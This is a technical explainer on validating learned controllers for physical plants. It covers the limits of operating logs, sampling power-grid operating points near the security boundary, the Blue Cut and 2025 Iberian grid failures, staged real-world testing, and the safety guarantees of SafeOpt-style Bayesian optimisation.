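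Human operators obscure causes in the same way. The experts whom Scaramuzza and Tamburri interviewed believed that driving the cable-burying vehicle faster causes load peaks, but the logs showed no consistent effect. Scaramuzza and Tamburri count the belief as refuted, yet they also point out that crews accelerate mainly when conditions are good, or adjust the water jets beforehand. These habits could hide an effect of speed in the logs, which weakens the refutation. A learned controller that treated speed as harmless might accelerate in the conditions where the crews did not.

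Some correlations are spurious. In a later project, very dense soil seemed to prevent load peaks, but a closer look at the cable involved showed that it did not. Good documentation can help rule out such errors, but it is often missing. *Data Driven Diagnosis for Large Cyber-Physical-Systems with Minimal Prior Information* (2025) reports that even for SWaT, a research plant, the causal assumptions could not be fully validated.

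Records from a plant that runs steadily contain even less variation. Nijsse and colleagues applied their method to a log from a boiler and steam turbine in which almost nothing switched on or off. They found no relations between actuators and flows, and only three weak balances.

### Pooling data from many plants

Operators can gain more experience by pooling records from many plants. Ten years without a failure at each of 300 identical plants add up to 3,000 plant-years, enough to support the bound of one failure in 1,000 years. Pooled records can also cover more varied conditions. The cable-burying vehicle's first project was in uniform sand, so its logs couldn't show whether boulders cause load peaks. Logs from the second project, with 11 cables in harder ground, suggested that boulders contribute to load peaks when they coincide with denser soil.

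But plants are seldom identical. Nijsse and colleagues note that a detector trained at one plant generalises poorly to others, and an average over 300 plants can hide a worn valve at one of them. If all the plants use the old controller, pooling their records also doesn't account for the change of controller.

Near misses are more common than failures, so they provide more data per year, but they help only if they develop in the same way as failures. Scaramuzza and Tamburri defined a peak as a load 2.5 or 3 standard deviations above its recent average. After a calm stretch, such a peak may be far below the force at which the guide retracts, because the definition measures how unusual a load is rather than how close it is to that force.

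### Generating rare events

Engineers can also create the events missing from the records. *Learning from Mutants* (2018) describes making small changes to SWaT's control code to produce examples of abnormal behaviour without waiting for a fault. Engineers can generate many more examples by sampling a simulator near the boundary of the safe set. Because they choose the actions, they can also separate cause from correlation and test the new controller.

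However, the results apply to the real plant only as far as the simulator matches it. If engineers fitted the simulator to the old logs, it has the same gaps. Simulated events also don't show how often real ones occur. Importance sampling can correct for simulating too many events, but only if engineers already know how likely the underlying disturbances are.

### Detecting unfamiliar states

A third option is to accept the gaps in the log and watch for them during operation. Feng and colleagues' program, for example, flags any change in a sensor reading that fits none of the patterns in the log, and a backup controller could then take over. This option addresses the change of controller most directly, because the alarm sounds when the new controller leaves the states that the old one visited.

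But an unfamiliar state isn't necessarily dangerous. Feng and colleagues warn that a log covering only part of normal operation can cause many false alarms. In the car example, the alarm would sound as soon as the car came within 100 m at 20 m/s. That leaves 60 m in which to act, but it forces the learned controller to drive like the old driver.

The opposite error, missing a dangerous state because it looks familiar, is more serious. In one attack on the simulated water network, the attacker altered a tank-level reading on its way to a controller while the reported level stayed in its normal range. The language model's detector raised the alarm for only 19% of the attack, and the conventional detectors for at most 23%. The same error can occur with the car if it measures only distance and speed. On ice that limits its deceleration to 1 m/s², the car needs 200 m to stop from 20 m/s. At that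 speed and a distance of 100 m, it is already in an unrecoverable state, even though both readings appear in the driver's records of every trip.

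## How is a physics-based simulator searched for critical states?

Records of normal operation contain few critical states, but engineers can produce as many as they want with a physics-based simulator if they know which conditions to simulate. Power grids are the best-documented example because researchers have published their test grids along with their results. **Dynamic security assessment** checks whether a grid stays within its limits and remains stable after a disturbance. Checking one operating point is routine, but finding the points near the boundary between secure and insecure is hard because there are far more points than anyone could simulate.

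### How an operating point gets its label

Engineers describe an operating point by listing the demand at each bus, the voltage at each generator, and the output of every generator except one. The remaining generator supplies the rest of the power needed. The simulator then solves the power flow equations for the voltage at every bus and the flow on every line. If all of these are within their limits, the point is feasible.

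A feasible point may still be unstable. To test the response to small disturbances, the simulator approximates the generators' equations of motion by linear ones, whose solutions are oscillations that grow or fade. If an oscillation swings with angular frequency ω while its size changes as e^(σt), its damping ratio is

ζ = −σ / √(σ² + ω²).

*A Dataset Generation Toolbox for Dynamic Security Assessment* (Giraud, Charles and colleagues, 2025) defines an operating point as secure if it is feasible and its least damped oscillation has a damping ratio of at least 3%. At that ratio, each swing is about 17% smaller than the one before. At zero the swings never fade, and below zero they grow and the grid becomes unstable, so the 3% threshold includes some margin.

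Assessing a large disturbance requires a time-domain simulation, which follows the motion of the generators step by step. Arowolo, Yang and Cremer (2026), in *Revisiting data-driven dynamic security assessment with a tabular foundation model*, simulate a short circuit at one bus, which protective equipment clears after 0.1 seconds by disconnecting a line. If one generator gets a full turn ahead of another within ten seconds, the operating point is insecure for that contingency. Engineers can also express the margin as an amount of demand. Tran and colleagues increase the load in steps until the power flow equations no longer have a solution, which marks the limit of voltage stability.

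### Why uniform sampling wastes effort

The simplest search simulates evenly spaced operating points. *Efficient Database Generation for Data-driven Security Assessment of Power Systems* (Thams, Venzke and colleagues, 2018) did this exhaustively for a grid with 14 buses and five generators. Varying the generator outputs in steps of 1 MW gave about 2.5 million combinations for a single pattern of demand. Only 1,457 of them, or 0.06%, had a damping ratio between 2.75% and 3.25%. Those 1,457 points are enough to draw the boundary, and the rest add almost nothing. For a grid with 162 buses, the same search would need 7.6 × 10²⁹ operating points.

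Drawing a random sample avoids the astronomical count, but most random points are infeasible. Venzke, Molzahn and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Efficient Creation of Datasets for Data-Driven Power System Applications*, estimated that at most 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ of the space could contain feasible points for a 118-bus grid with 72 adjustable settings. The fraction can be this small even if no single setting has a tight limit. If each of the 72 settings could use 58% of its range, the usable fraction would be 0.58⁷², or about 10⁻¹⁷.

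Importance sampling improves on this by using a first batch of even samples to decide where to draw the next. Engineers fit a bell-shaped distribution to the samples that fell near the boundary and draw more from it. The weakness is that the first batch contains few useful samples. Giraud and colleagues drew 4,000 points evenly for each of two grids, and only 110 (2.8%) on the 39-bus grid and 138 (3.5%) on the 162-bus grid had damping ratios between 2.75% and 3.25%. These shares are probably higher than usual, because the chosen level of demand puts the damping ratio close to 3% when the grid runs at the lowest cost. A distribution fitted to 110 points can miss parts of the boundary where none of them lie.

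### Cutting away infeasible regions

Researchers at the Technical University of Denmark have developed a method that first discards regions with no feasible points and then searches what remains. It relies on a **convex relaxation**, a looser version of the grid's equations and limits. A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points, which allows a solver to find the nearest point of the region with certainty. The true feasible region is not convex, but it lies entirely inside the relaxed one, so any point that violates the relaxed conditions is infeasible.

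The program first tightens the bounds on every voltage and on the difference in phase angle between the two ends of every line. It does this by calculating the largest and smallest values that the relaxed conditions permit. The new bounds are often narrower than the official limits. They also tighten the relaxation, so repeating the calculation can narrow them further. According to Venzke and colleagues, this step leaves about 10% of the original space for the 39-bus grid and 0.06% for the 162-bus grid.

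The program then makes straight cuts. It picks a random point p from the remaining space. If p violates the relaxed conditions, the program finds the nearest point q that satisfies them and discards every point x for which

(q − p) · (x − q) < 0.

These are all the points on p's side of the flat surface that passes through q at right angles to the line from p to q. With more than three settings, the surface is a hyperplane. The cut can't remove a feasible point. If a feasible point were on p's side, the straight line from it to q would lie inside the relaxed region, because that region is convex. Points on this line close to q would then be nearer to p than q is, which is impossible because q is the region's nearest point to p.

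Suppose x and y are the deviations of two generators from their usual output, in tens of megawatts, and the relaxed region is a disc of radius 5 around the origin. For p = (8, 6), the nearest allowed point is q = (4, 3), and the cut removes every point with 4x + 3y > 25, including (10, 0). The 2018 version of the method would have kept (10, 0), which is 6.3 from p, because it removed only a sphere around p, here with a radius of 5. In a test that counted only generator outputs, spheres left about a tenth of the space after 50 rounds, while hyperplane cuts left about a hundred-thousandth.

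The program draws each new random point from the space that earlier cuts have left. With voltages included and up to 1,000 rounds, the fraction of the space remaining was 7 × 10⁻⁸ for the 39-bus grid and 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ for the 162-bus grid. But the relaxation is loose enough that much of the remaining space is still infeasible. Venzke and colleagues drew 10,000 points from the remaining space for the 162-bus grid, and none was feasible. For each point, the program had to solve a slower, exact problem to find a feasible one nearby.

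### Walking to the boundary

The feasible points serve as starting points for **directed walks**. At each step, the program changes the output of each generator slightly and recalculates the damping ratio to find the direction that leads to the boundary fastest. With the distance to the boundary defined as d = |ζ − 3%|, the next operating point is

x − α∇d,

where ∇d is the direction in which d grows fastest and α is the step size. The steps shrink in four stages as d falls. Large steps cross the uninteresting region with few simulations, and small ones keep the walk from jumping over the boundary. An engineer looking for the last possible braking point of a car could do the same by moving the start of braking 20 m closer to the wall at first, and 1 m at a time later.

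Giraud and colleagues allowed each walk 30 steps to reach the band between 2.75% and 3.25%. When a walk reaches it, the program saves the point, checks its neighbours and continues for up to 15 small steps, changing one generator at a time. The walk changes only generator outputs and can push a voltage outside its limits, so the program checks every saved point again, moves infeasible ones to a feasible point nearby and recalculates their damping.

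On the 14-bus grid, the 2018 version found all 1,457 boundary points in less than four minutes. The exhaustive search took more than nine hours and importance sampling took 37 minutes. On the 162-bus grid, the walks found 183,295 boundary points in 37 hours, compared with 901 for importance sampling in 36 hours. These searches also covered contingencies. To save time, each step considered only the line failure that looked most critical, which was the right choice in about 95% of cases on the 14-bus grid. Thams and colleagues then checked the points that looked secure or nearly secure against the full list of contingencies. This check took two-thirds of the time on the 162-bus grid.

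Each walk follows the slope from its starting point, so a set of walks can miss part of the boundary. Giraud and colleagues saw this on the 162-bus grid, where the walks for one pair of generators covered only part of a clearly visible boundary. Using more starting points reduces this risk but can't eliminate it.

### What the classifiers learned

Even 183,295 points leave gaps, so engineers train a classifier on them to label the points in between. Giraud and colleagues used decision trees, which classify an operating point using up to five yes-or-no tests. For each grid, they trained one tree on each of three sets of 10,000 points, which came from uniform sampling, importance sampling and directed walks. In the directed-walk set, 85% of the points for the 39-bus grid and 79% for the 162-bus grid were in the band around 3%.

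They scored the trees with the **F1 score**. Let TP be the number of secure points that the tree accepts, FP the number of insecure points it accepts by mistake, and FN the number of secure points it rejects. Then

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

A perfect tree scores 1. The boundary test in the table uses only the directed-walk points with damping ratios between 2.9% and 3.1%.

| Training points | 39-bus grid, own test set | 39-bus grid, boundary | 162-bus grid, own test set | 162-bus grid, boundary |
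|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.42 |
| Importance sampling | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.48 |
| Directed walks | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.72 |

A score of 0.98 on uniform samples is therefore almost no evidence that a tree classifies critical states well. If half the points in a test set are secure, a tree that labels every point secure scores 0.67, the same as the uniformly trained tree at the boundary of the 39-bus grid. The trees trained on directed walks also did well far from the boundary, scoring 0.95 and 0.99 on the uniform test sets. The boundary test favours them because its points came from the same method as their training data. But they also beat the uniformly trained trees on test sets generated by importance sampling, by 0.91 to 0.62 and by 0.82 to 0.76.

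Their scores of 0.77 and 0.72 at the boundary still mean many errors, and F1 doesn't show how many of them are dangerous. With 50 secure and 50 insecure points, a tree that accepts 40 secure and 20 insecure ones has an F1 of 0.73, and a third of the points it accepts are insecure. A tree that accepts 29 secure points and one insecure point has almost the same F1, but is far safer for a controller that relies on the label.

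Most of the errors were close to the 3% line, where they matter less because a damping ratio of 2.95% is hardly worse than 3.05%. Engineers can allow for them by training the classifier with a stricter threshold, though it will then reject some secure points. The errors above 3% are more troubling. They often involved feasibility and were rarely due to stability alone. The walks follow the damping ratio, so they sample the stability boundary densely but reach voltage and line limits only by chance. A controller trained to minimise costs will also operate near these limits more often than random test points fall there.

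The balance of secure and insecure training points also matters. In a second experiment on the 162-bus grid, Giraud and colleagues compared an unbalanced set of boundary samples with a balanced selection from the same data. Balancing raised the boundary score from 0.59 to 0.85. Training on boundary samples alone can reduce accuracy. Venzke and colleagues' neural network for the 39-bus grid was 75% accurate when trained on the full dataset, but only 39% accurate when trained on just the boundary samples. The 2025 tests included no contingencies or renewable generation, so they show the value of boundary samples on an easier problem than the one operators face.

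### Simulating where the surrogate is uncertain

The program can also use a surrogate to choose the next simulation, instead of following a slope. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Expanding the Transient Stability Region of Attraction of Networked Grid-Interactive Inverters* for small networks of inverters, the electronic devices that connect solar farms and batteries to a grid. They wanted to find the states after a fault from which the network returns to its steady state. They started with a small region of states from which they could prove that the network returns. Outside that region, they fitted a Gaussian process, a surrogate that estimates stability and gives the uncertainty of that estimate.

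The program considers only states that the surrogate rates as more likely stable than not, and simulates the most uncertain of them. The search so moves outwards from the known region and spends little time on states that are unlikely to be stable. Each stable simulation provides extra labels without further simulation, because the network must also recover from every state it passed through on the way back. The program adds a state to the region only if the surrogate's estimate, minus three times the uncertainty, is at least 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

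For four inverters, whose state has six variables, 220 simulations were enough. Simulating every point of an evenly spaced grid at a comparable resolution would have taken 1.1 billion simulations. In two-dimensional cross-sections, the resulting region was on average 4.4 times as large as the proven one. The added part is unproven, however, and depends on the surrogate's assumption that stability varies smoothly between simulated states. Six variables are also very few compared with the thousands in a national power grid.

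### Building physics into the surrogate

On a large grid, even a well-chosen set of simulations takes a lot of computation, and a surrogate trained on them can fail when the grid changes. A surrogate with some physics built in needs less data and should handle such changes better. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Knowledge-data fusion framework for frequency security assessment in low-inertia power systems*, using the grid of the Chinese province of Yunnan, which has 3,734 nodes and gets almost half its power from renewables.

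The surrogate predicts how the grid's frequency changes after a sudden loss of power. The frequency drops until the remaining generators increase their output. It drops faster if the grid has little rotating mass, as happens when solar and wind farms replace conventional generators. The grid is insecure if the frequency falls too fast, gets too low or settles too far from its normal value.

The surrogate uses physics in two places. First, Zhang and colleagues used a simplified model that treats the whole grid as a single rotating mass. This model is too crude for operators to rely on, but it is fast and holds under all conditions. They used it to generate artificial examples over a wider range of conditions than the real grid experiences, trained a neural network on these examples, and then refined the network with detailed simulations.

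Second, they made the network's outputs consistent with each other. The frequency falls to its lowest point along a curve close to a parabola. If it starts to fall at 0.2 Hz per second and reaches its lowest point after 4 seconds, the total drop must be about 0.4 Hz, which is half of 0.2 × 4. A predicted drop of 1 Hz would contradict the other two numbers. Training penalises such contradictions, and a final layer of the network corrects any that remain.

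One detailed simulation takes about 40 seconds, and checking all the listed faults at one operating point takes 1.5 hours. The surrogate does the same check in 0.7 seconds. For the 97 operating conditions in the study, this cuts the time from about six days to just over a minute. The surrogate correctly classified 98% of the cases as secure, warning or insecure, compared with 97% for a network without physics and 94% for the simplified model alone.

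The benefit of the physics was clearer under new conditions. Zhang and colleagues trained the networks only on cases with 45% and 55% renewable power and tested them at 40%, 50% and 60%. The accuracy of the network without physics fell to 94%, while the combined surrogate stayed at 97.96%. The combined surrogate also needed 951 simulations to bring its average error below 5%, compared with 3,804 without physics. When they made the simplified model much less accurate, the surrogate's average error rose only from 2.3% to 2.6%.

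This is good evidence that physics helps, but the test conditions were at most five percentage points outside the training range. An accuracy of 98% means two or three wrong labels among the about 130 faults in each operating condition. The overall figure doesn't show how many of these errors are insecure cases labelled as secure. Accuracy here means agreement with the detailed simulator, and only experiments can reveal the simulator's own errors.

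### Contingencies that are not on the list

Another way to run fewer simulations is to use a model already trained on other data. Arowolo and colleagues used TabPFN, a **tabular foundation model** that its developers trained on 100 million artificial tables. Given a table of labelled and unlabelled operating points, it predicts the missing labels without further training.

They tested it on a 68-bus grid with 22 contingencies. With 120 labelled points per contingency, it reached an average macro F1 of about 90%. Macro F1 is the mean of two F1 scores, one with secure points as the positive class and one with insecure points. The best conventional method scored about five percentage points lower with the same data. Simulating 120 points takes about 24 seconds of computing, compared with 40 minutes for the 12,000 points typical in such studies.

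But the model recognised only 81% of the insecure points and classed the rest as secure. With 12,000 labelled points it recognised 96%, slightly fewer than two of the conventional methods did. The test points came from the same random distribution as the labelled ones. The decision trees scored much lower near the boundary than on uniform samples, and we should expect the same of this model.

These figures apply only to contingencies for which the model has labelled examples. The readings before a fault aren't enough to predict the outcome of a new contingency, because the outcome also depends on where the fault occurs, how long it lasts and which line the protection disconnects. For example, three of the 22 contingencies start with the same short circuit at bus 54. If the protection then disconnects the line to bus 55, 90% of the operating points are secure, but if it disconnects the line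 to bus 53, only 52% are. At least 38% of the operating points are therefore secure in the first case and insecure in the second. The readings before the fault are identical in both cases, so a classifier that sees only those readings will mislabel each of these points in one of the two cases, however much data it has.

Including a description of the contingency in the model's inputs helps somewhat. Arowolo and colleagues added the electrical distance between the faulty bus and each of eight reference buses, and the change in these distances once the line is disconnected. The model can then use what it learned from similar contingencies. This worked fairly well if the list already contained another fault at the same bus, but much less well for a fault at a new bus.

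Adding ten labelled points for the new contingency raised the model's balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of secure and insecure points it classified correctly, which is 50% for pure guessing) to 87% for a new contingency at a known bus and 80% at a new bus. Simulating ten points takes about two seconds on this grid. On the Yunnan grid, where each simulation takes 40 seconds, it would take less than seven minutes, so an operator could do it between two of the 15-minute checks that European rules require.

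Arowolo and colleagues think that ten points help mainly because they show how often the new contingency is insecure, which lets the model adjust its boundary. If so, ten random points are of little use for contingencies that are rarely insecure. When 1% of the operating points are insecure, ten random points will include no insecure ones about 90% of the time. Engineers would have to look for the insecure points deliberately, for example with directed walks.

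## How do controlled experiments correct the model without causing an accident?

If a simulated car brakes at 5 m/s² but the real one brakes at only 4 m/s², the real car needs 50 m to stop from 20 m/s instead of 40 m, and a controller trained in the simulator may brake too late. More simulations wouldn't help, because they would all contain the same error, so someone has to test the brakes on a real car.

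Bernstein (2024), in *Research Directions for Resilient Control of Cyber-Physical Systems*, argues that this problem is general because no model captures the full complexity of a physical system. A controller trained on a model is therefore tuned to that model rather than to the plant. Only trial and error, judgement and experience show which neglected effects matter, and learning from failure is often expensive, so experiments have to reveal the model's error while the margin is still large.

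### Two grid failures that the models missed

In both of the following events, ordinary equipment disconnected when the grid needed it to stay connected. Neither event involved an AI controller, but a controller trained in a simulator without these disconnections would have learned to treat the states before them as safe.

On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut wildfire in Southern California caused 15 short circuits on high-voltage lines. Protective equipment cleared each of them normally, within about 0.06 seconds. After one of them, the grid lost 1,178 MW of solar power, even though the fault had not cut off any solar plant. NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, explains most of the loss in its 2017 report, *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report*.

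About 700 MW disconnected because inverters measured a frequency below 57 Hz. The true frequency never fell below 59.867 Hz, but the short circuit had distorted the voltage wave the inverters used to calculate it. Manufacturers had set them to disconnect within 10 milliseconds, which is less than one cycle of the wave. Many manufacturers believed a NERC standard required this. Inverters supplying another 450 MW or so stopped supplying current because the voltage had dropped below 90% of normal, and these inverters took about two minutes to recover. Roughly 100 MW more disconnected for reasons the manufacturers had not yet found.

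The task force that investigated the event also ran simulations, but its software could not represent the false frequency readings, so simulating more faults in it would never have revealed the largest part of the loss. The manufacturers revealed it with an experiment, in which they played recordings of the distorted wave from nearby substations into real inverters. One type of inverter indicated a frequency very close to 57 Hz, and its manufacturer and the grid operator agreed on a five-second delay before disconnection.

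Even where the software could represent the equipment, the models gave different results. Two teams simulated an unlikely worst case in which every solar plant with a voltage below 90% disconnects. The frequency fell to 59.37 Hz in one model, low enough to trigger automatic power cuts. It fell only to 59.62 Hz in the other, which assumed a different pattern of generation and demand.

The grid operators then found seven more such losses on other days up to May 2017. Large losses after ordinary faults have continued. WECC's *Inverter Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection* lists four in 2024, the largest of which removed 1,046 MW of solar and wind power.

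The second event was the blackout of 28 April 2025, which cut power to more than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission grid operators, calls it the first European blackout caused by overvoltage. Generators can hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, which flows back and forth in a grid without doing useful work. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output, so when their output fell, they absorbed less and the voltage rose.

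According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a transformer near Granada disconnected at 12:32:57 because of overvoltage and took 355 MW of generation with it. Another 727 MW and then 928 MW followed within 21 seconds, and each loss pushed the voltage higher. Automatic power cuts worked as designed, but engineers had designed them mainly to handle a shortage of generation. By 12:33:24, the last link to France had disconnected.

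About a minute before the first of these trips, the voltage on the 400 kV network was below 420 kV, within its limits. But Spain allowed up to 435 kV, and some generators only had to stay connected up to that same voltage, so the official margin could be zero. Power Magazine reports that in practice some plants disconnected even at voltages the rules required them to withstand, and that some did so without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. Small rooftop systems also disconnected, and grid operators could neither observe nor control most of them.

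A model can also calculate the voltage in the wrong place. EPRI, a US research institute for the electricity industry, notes that fast changes on the 400 kV side caused overvoltage on the 220 kV side. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) therefore models both the transmission network's voltage and the voltage that each protective relay measures. With this change, a simulated 2,000-bus grid reproduced the mechanism of the blackout.

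Tests of individual plants could have found the wrong settings in both events. But nobody could have tested the whole chain of disconnections on a working grid, so engineers have to test the parts and simulate the combination. The expert panel recommends that grid operators check protection settings and investigate every unexpected disconnection during normal operation. Such a disconnection acts as an experiment because it reveals a wrong setting on a day when the grid can cope with it.

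### Testing in order of risk

Engineers usually start with component tests, where a mistake would do little harm, and move to riskier tests as the model improves. A brake or an inverter on a test bench can fail without endangering anyone, but the test doesn't show how the rest of the plant would react. The inverter tests after the Blue Cut fire had this limitation because the recorded wave stayed the same whatever the inverter did. On a real grid, an inverter that disconnects changes the voltage for every other inverter.

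A **hardware-in-the-loop** rig closes this gap by connecting real equipment to a simulator that runs in real time. For a car, the simulator calculates the speed and distance sensor readings and sends them to the real control computer. The computer sends back a brake command, which the simulator uses to calculate the next readings. This reveals delays, rounding errors and faulty measurements in the real electronics, and any crash is only simulated. The rest of the plant is still a model, though. If the simulator produces only clean voltage waves, an inverter can pass the test and still disconnect when a real fault distorts the wave.

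A scaled-down plant, such as the SWaT water-treatment plant in Singapore, replaces the simulation with real physics. But a small plant can behave differently from a full-size one. A tank with one-tenth the length, width and height has a hundredth of the surface and a thousandth of the volume. That gives it ten times as much surface per litre, so its contents cool roughly ten times as fast. A heating controller that works on the small tank may react too strongly on the large one.

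In **shadow running**, the new controller receives live readings from the real plant and calculates its actions, but the old controller stays in charge. Engineers can check whether the new controller handles real sensor data and whether any of its proposed actions look dangerous, but they can't see what those actions would lead to. If a human driver always starts to brake 100 m from a wall, the shadow controller may propose to keep going, but the car slows down anyway, so engineers never learn whether the controller would have braked in time at 50 m.

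Zech, Hammes and colleagues (2026), in *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation*, report that shadow running does not work for heating and ventilation. This is probably because the temperature an hour from now depends on which controller ran the heating. They also rule out testing two controllers in neighbouring zones, because conflicting strategies could waste energy and make people uncomfortable. They therefore test in simulation first, but when they moved a reinforcement-learning controller from the simulator to a university building, the gap between the two was larger than they had expected. Buildings can tolerate such errors because their walls store heat and safety devices prevent dangerous states, but a similar error in a car could be fatal.

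The last stage is to test the real plant in small steps. Aircraft testers call this expanding the flight envelope, the range of speeds, altitudes and manoeuvres in which an aircraft may fly. They begin well inside the envelope, where predictions are most reliable. At each new speed, they make the wings vibrate slightly and measure the damping, which is how quickly the vibration fades. If the damping matches the prediction, they go a little faster. If it starts to fall at a lower speed than predicted, they stop and correct the model before the vibration can grow.

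The car's engineers can proceed in the same way. From 10 m/s with 60 m of free road, the car stops in time if its brakes deliver at least 0.83 m/s², which is possible even on ice. If the engineers measure about 4.5 m/s², they can try 15 m/s, which requires 1.9 m/s², and then 20 m/s, which requires 3.3 m/s². Each later test relies only on braking that the previous test has shown. The test at 15 m/s is useful because brakes get hotter at higher speeds and may become weaker.

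### Correcting the model with the measurements

**System identification** means fitting a model to the plant's response, ideally to inputs that engineers have chosen for the purpose. It can resolve the ambiguity that operating records leave when the old controller always applies the correction u = −kx to a deviation x. Engineers keep this controller running and add a small test signal e, so that u = −kx + e. If the plant's next deviation is ax + bu, it becomes

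(a − bk)x + be.

With k = 1, the plant with a = 1 and b = 0.5 and the plant with a = 1.5 and b = 1 produced identical records. If x = 2 and e = 0.4, the next deviation is 1.2 in the first plant and 1.4 in the second. From this difference, the engineers can tell, without trying gentler corrections, that such corrections would make the second plant unstable.

Measurement noise can hide small differences. If each measurement has a typical error of 0.5, a single nudge can't reliably reveal a difference of 0.2. Averaging 100 nudges reduces the typical error to 0.05, provided the errors are independent. Halving the nudge makes the test safer, but the engineers then need four times as many repetitions for the same relative precision.

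A best estimate is still not enough to calculate a safe set. Suppose three braking tests from 10 m/s end after 9.8, 10.4 and 11.1 m. The formula v²/(2d) gives decelerations of 5.1, 4.8 and 4.5 m/s². At the average of 4.8 m/s², the car needs 41.7 m to stop from 20 m/s. If the controller therefore starts braking 41.7 m from the wall, the car hits the wall whenever the brakes perform as they did in the third test, because stopping then takes 44.4 m.

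In **conformance testing**, engineers compare the model with measured runs and widen its uncertainty range until the model covers every run. Here the model would allow any deceleration from 4.5 to 5.1 m/s², and engineers would calculate the safe set using the worst value in that range.

The measured range is a weak guide to future runs. After three runs, there is a one-in-four chance that the next falls below all of them, because each of the four is equally likely to be the worst if conditions stay the same. After 99 runs, the chance is 1%. These odds don't hold when conditions change, so even 1,000 runs on a dry road don't establish the range for a wet one.

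Widening can also go too far. If a faulty sensor records a deceleration of 2 m/s² in one run, the model will require 100 m to stop from 20 m/s, and the car will hardly be able to use the road. Engineers should find out what caused such a reading before deciding whether to delete the run. In the Blue Cut event, the readings below 57 Hz were false but still the main cause of the loss.

A wider range of parameter values also can't make up for a missing mechanism. If a grid model has no rule that disconnects inverters on a false reading, changing its existing parameters will not produce that disconnection. Engineers could add an unexplained loss of 1,200 MW to every simulated fault, but this would make many secure operating points look insecure, so it is better to find the mechanism and model it.

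### Choosing experiments that are safe in the worst case

**SafeOpt**, an algorithm from 2015, automates the choice of small steps. It tunes a few controller settings on the real plant without a model of the plant's dynamics, but it needs at least one setting that is known to be safe.

Suppose engineers want to know how fast a car can be going when it reaches a fixed braking point. From 17 m/s, it stops 12 m short of the wall. If each additional metre per second costs at most 4 m of margin, all speeds up to 3 m/s higher are safe, because 12 − 4 × 3 = 0. More generally, let l(a) be the lowest margin that is plausible at a setting a, and let L be the steepest slope, meaning the most that the margin can change per unit. SafeOpt then counts another setting a′ as safe if

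l(a) − L · |a − a′| ≥ 0.

If the measured margin can be wrong by 2 m, l is 10 m and the first run shows only that speeds up to 19.5 m/s are safe. Suppose a second run at 19 m/s leaves a measured margin of 5 m. Subtracting the possible error leaves 3 m, which allows a speed 0.75 m/s higher than in that run and extends the safe range to 19.75 m/s. The steps get smaller as the car approaches its limit.

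SafeOpt combines all the runs in a Gaussian process, the type of surrogate that Liu and colleagues used for networks of inverters. With μ for the estimate at a setting and σ for its uncertainty, the lower bound is

l = μ − βσ,

where a larger β means more caution. Among the settings it counts as safe, the algorithm looks for those that might be the best so far and those that might clear new settings. It then tests the most uncertain of them.

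*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) describes the first use of this method on a real robot. The drone had to move 1 m to a new position, and the researchers scored each flight over five seconds. The algorithm tuned two numbers, which set how strongly the drone responded to its position error and to its speed. It could choose from 10,000 combinations, some of which would certainly have caused a crash. The first controller was stable but performed poorly, and the safety limit ruled out settings that performed much worse.

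None of the 30 flights violated the limit, and the drone ended up with a faster and smoother controller. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation, which picks informative settings without regard to safety, would have started with an unstable one. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) extends the algorithm to limits that are separate from performance, such as a minimum distance to an obstacle. These limits matter because a controller can follow its target closely on average and still overshoot. In a second task, the algorithm again tested only safe settings when it had the safety limits, but eventually tried an unsafe one without them.

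By the rule of three, thirty flights without a failure would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 10% per flight. This is only a rough guide because the algorithm chose each flight based on the earlier ones. A score over five seconds also can't show that the drone would stay safe indefinitely, as the definition of the safe set requires, because it would miss slower problems such as a motor gradually overheating.

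SafeOpt also can't cross an unsafe range of settings to reach another safe range, even if that range contains a better controller. GoSafe and its successor GoSafeOpt address this by sometimes testing a setting outside the range already found safe. They monitor the plant's state during the run and switch to a controller known to be safe before the plant reaches a state from which that controller could no longer recover. GoSafeOpt, which has been tested on a robot arm, learns from earlier safe runs which states still allow recovery. The switch works only from those states, so the method needs some knowledge of the boundary that engineers are trying to find.

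### When the safety guarantee fails

SafeOpt comes with a proof that all its tests are safe with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where engineers choose δ. In the version by Berkenkamp and colleagues, the proof requires

β = B + 4s√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)).

Here s describes the measurement noise, and γ is the most information the measurements so far could have provided. B is an upper bound on how irregular the true relation between settings and margin is, measured by a norm that depends on the surrogate's smoothness assumptions.

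The drone experiments set β to 2 instead of using this formula, and left out the slope L because it is hard to specify. Since β must be larger than B, 2 is too small whenever B is 2 or more. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, knew of no earlier implementation that used a proven value of β. In their simulations, such shortcuts led to significant violations of the error bounds even in fairly easy cases. SafeOpt stayed safe with a properly calculated β, but only if B was correct, and they know of no way to derive B from what engineers usually know about a plant.

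Their alternative, LoSBO, uses the Gaussian process only to decide which safe setting to test next. As in the car example, safety depends only on the slope and the largest possible measurement error, which engineers can understand and argue about. LoSBO performed well on artificial test functions, and in 2025 Fiedler and colleagues were working on applying it to a car's tracking controller.

This makes the slope critical. Fiedler and colleagues suggest taking it from physical knowledge or a detailed simulator, but the experiments are supposed to correct the simulator. In the car example, the stopping distance grows by v/a metres for each additional metre per second. With a = 5 m/s², the slope is at most 4 at speeds up to 20 m/s. Suppose the brakes really deliver 4 m/s² and the car again stops 12 m short of the wall from 17 m/s. The wall is then 48.1 m from the braking point. With a slope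 of 4, the 12 m margin allows another 3 m/s, so the rule permits a test at 20 m/s. But the car needs 50 m to stop from that speed, so it hits the wall at about 4 m/s.

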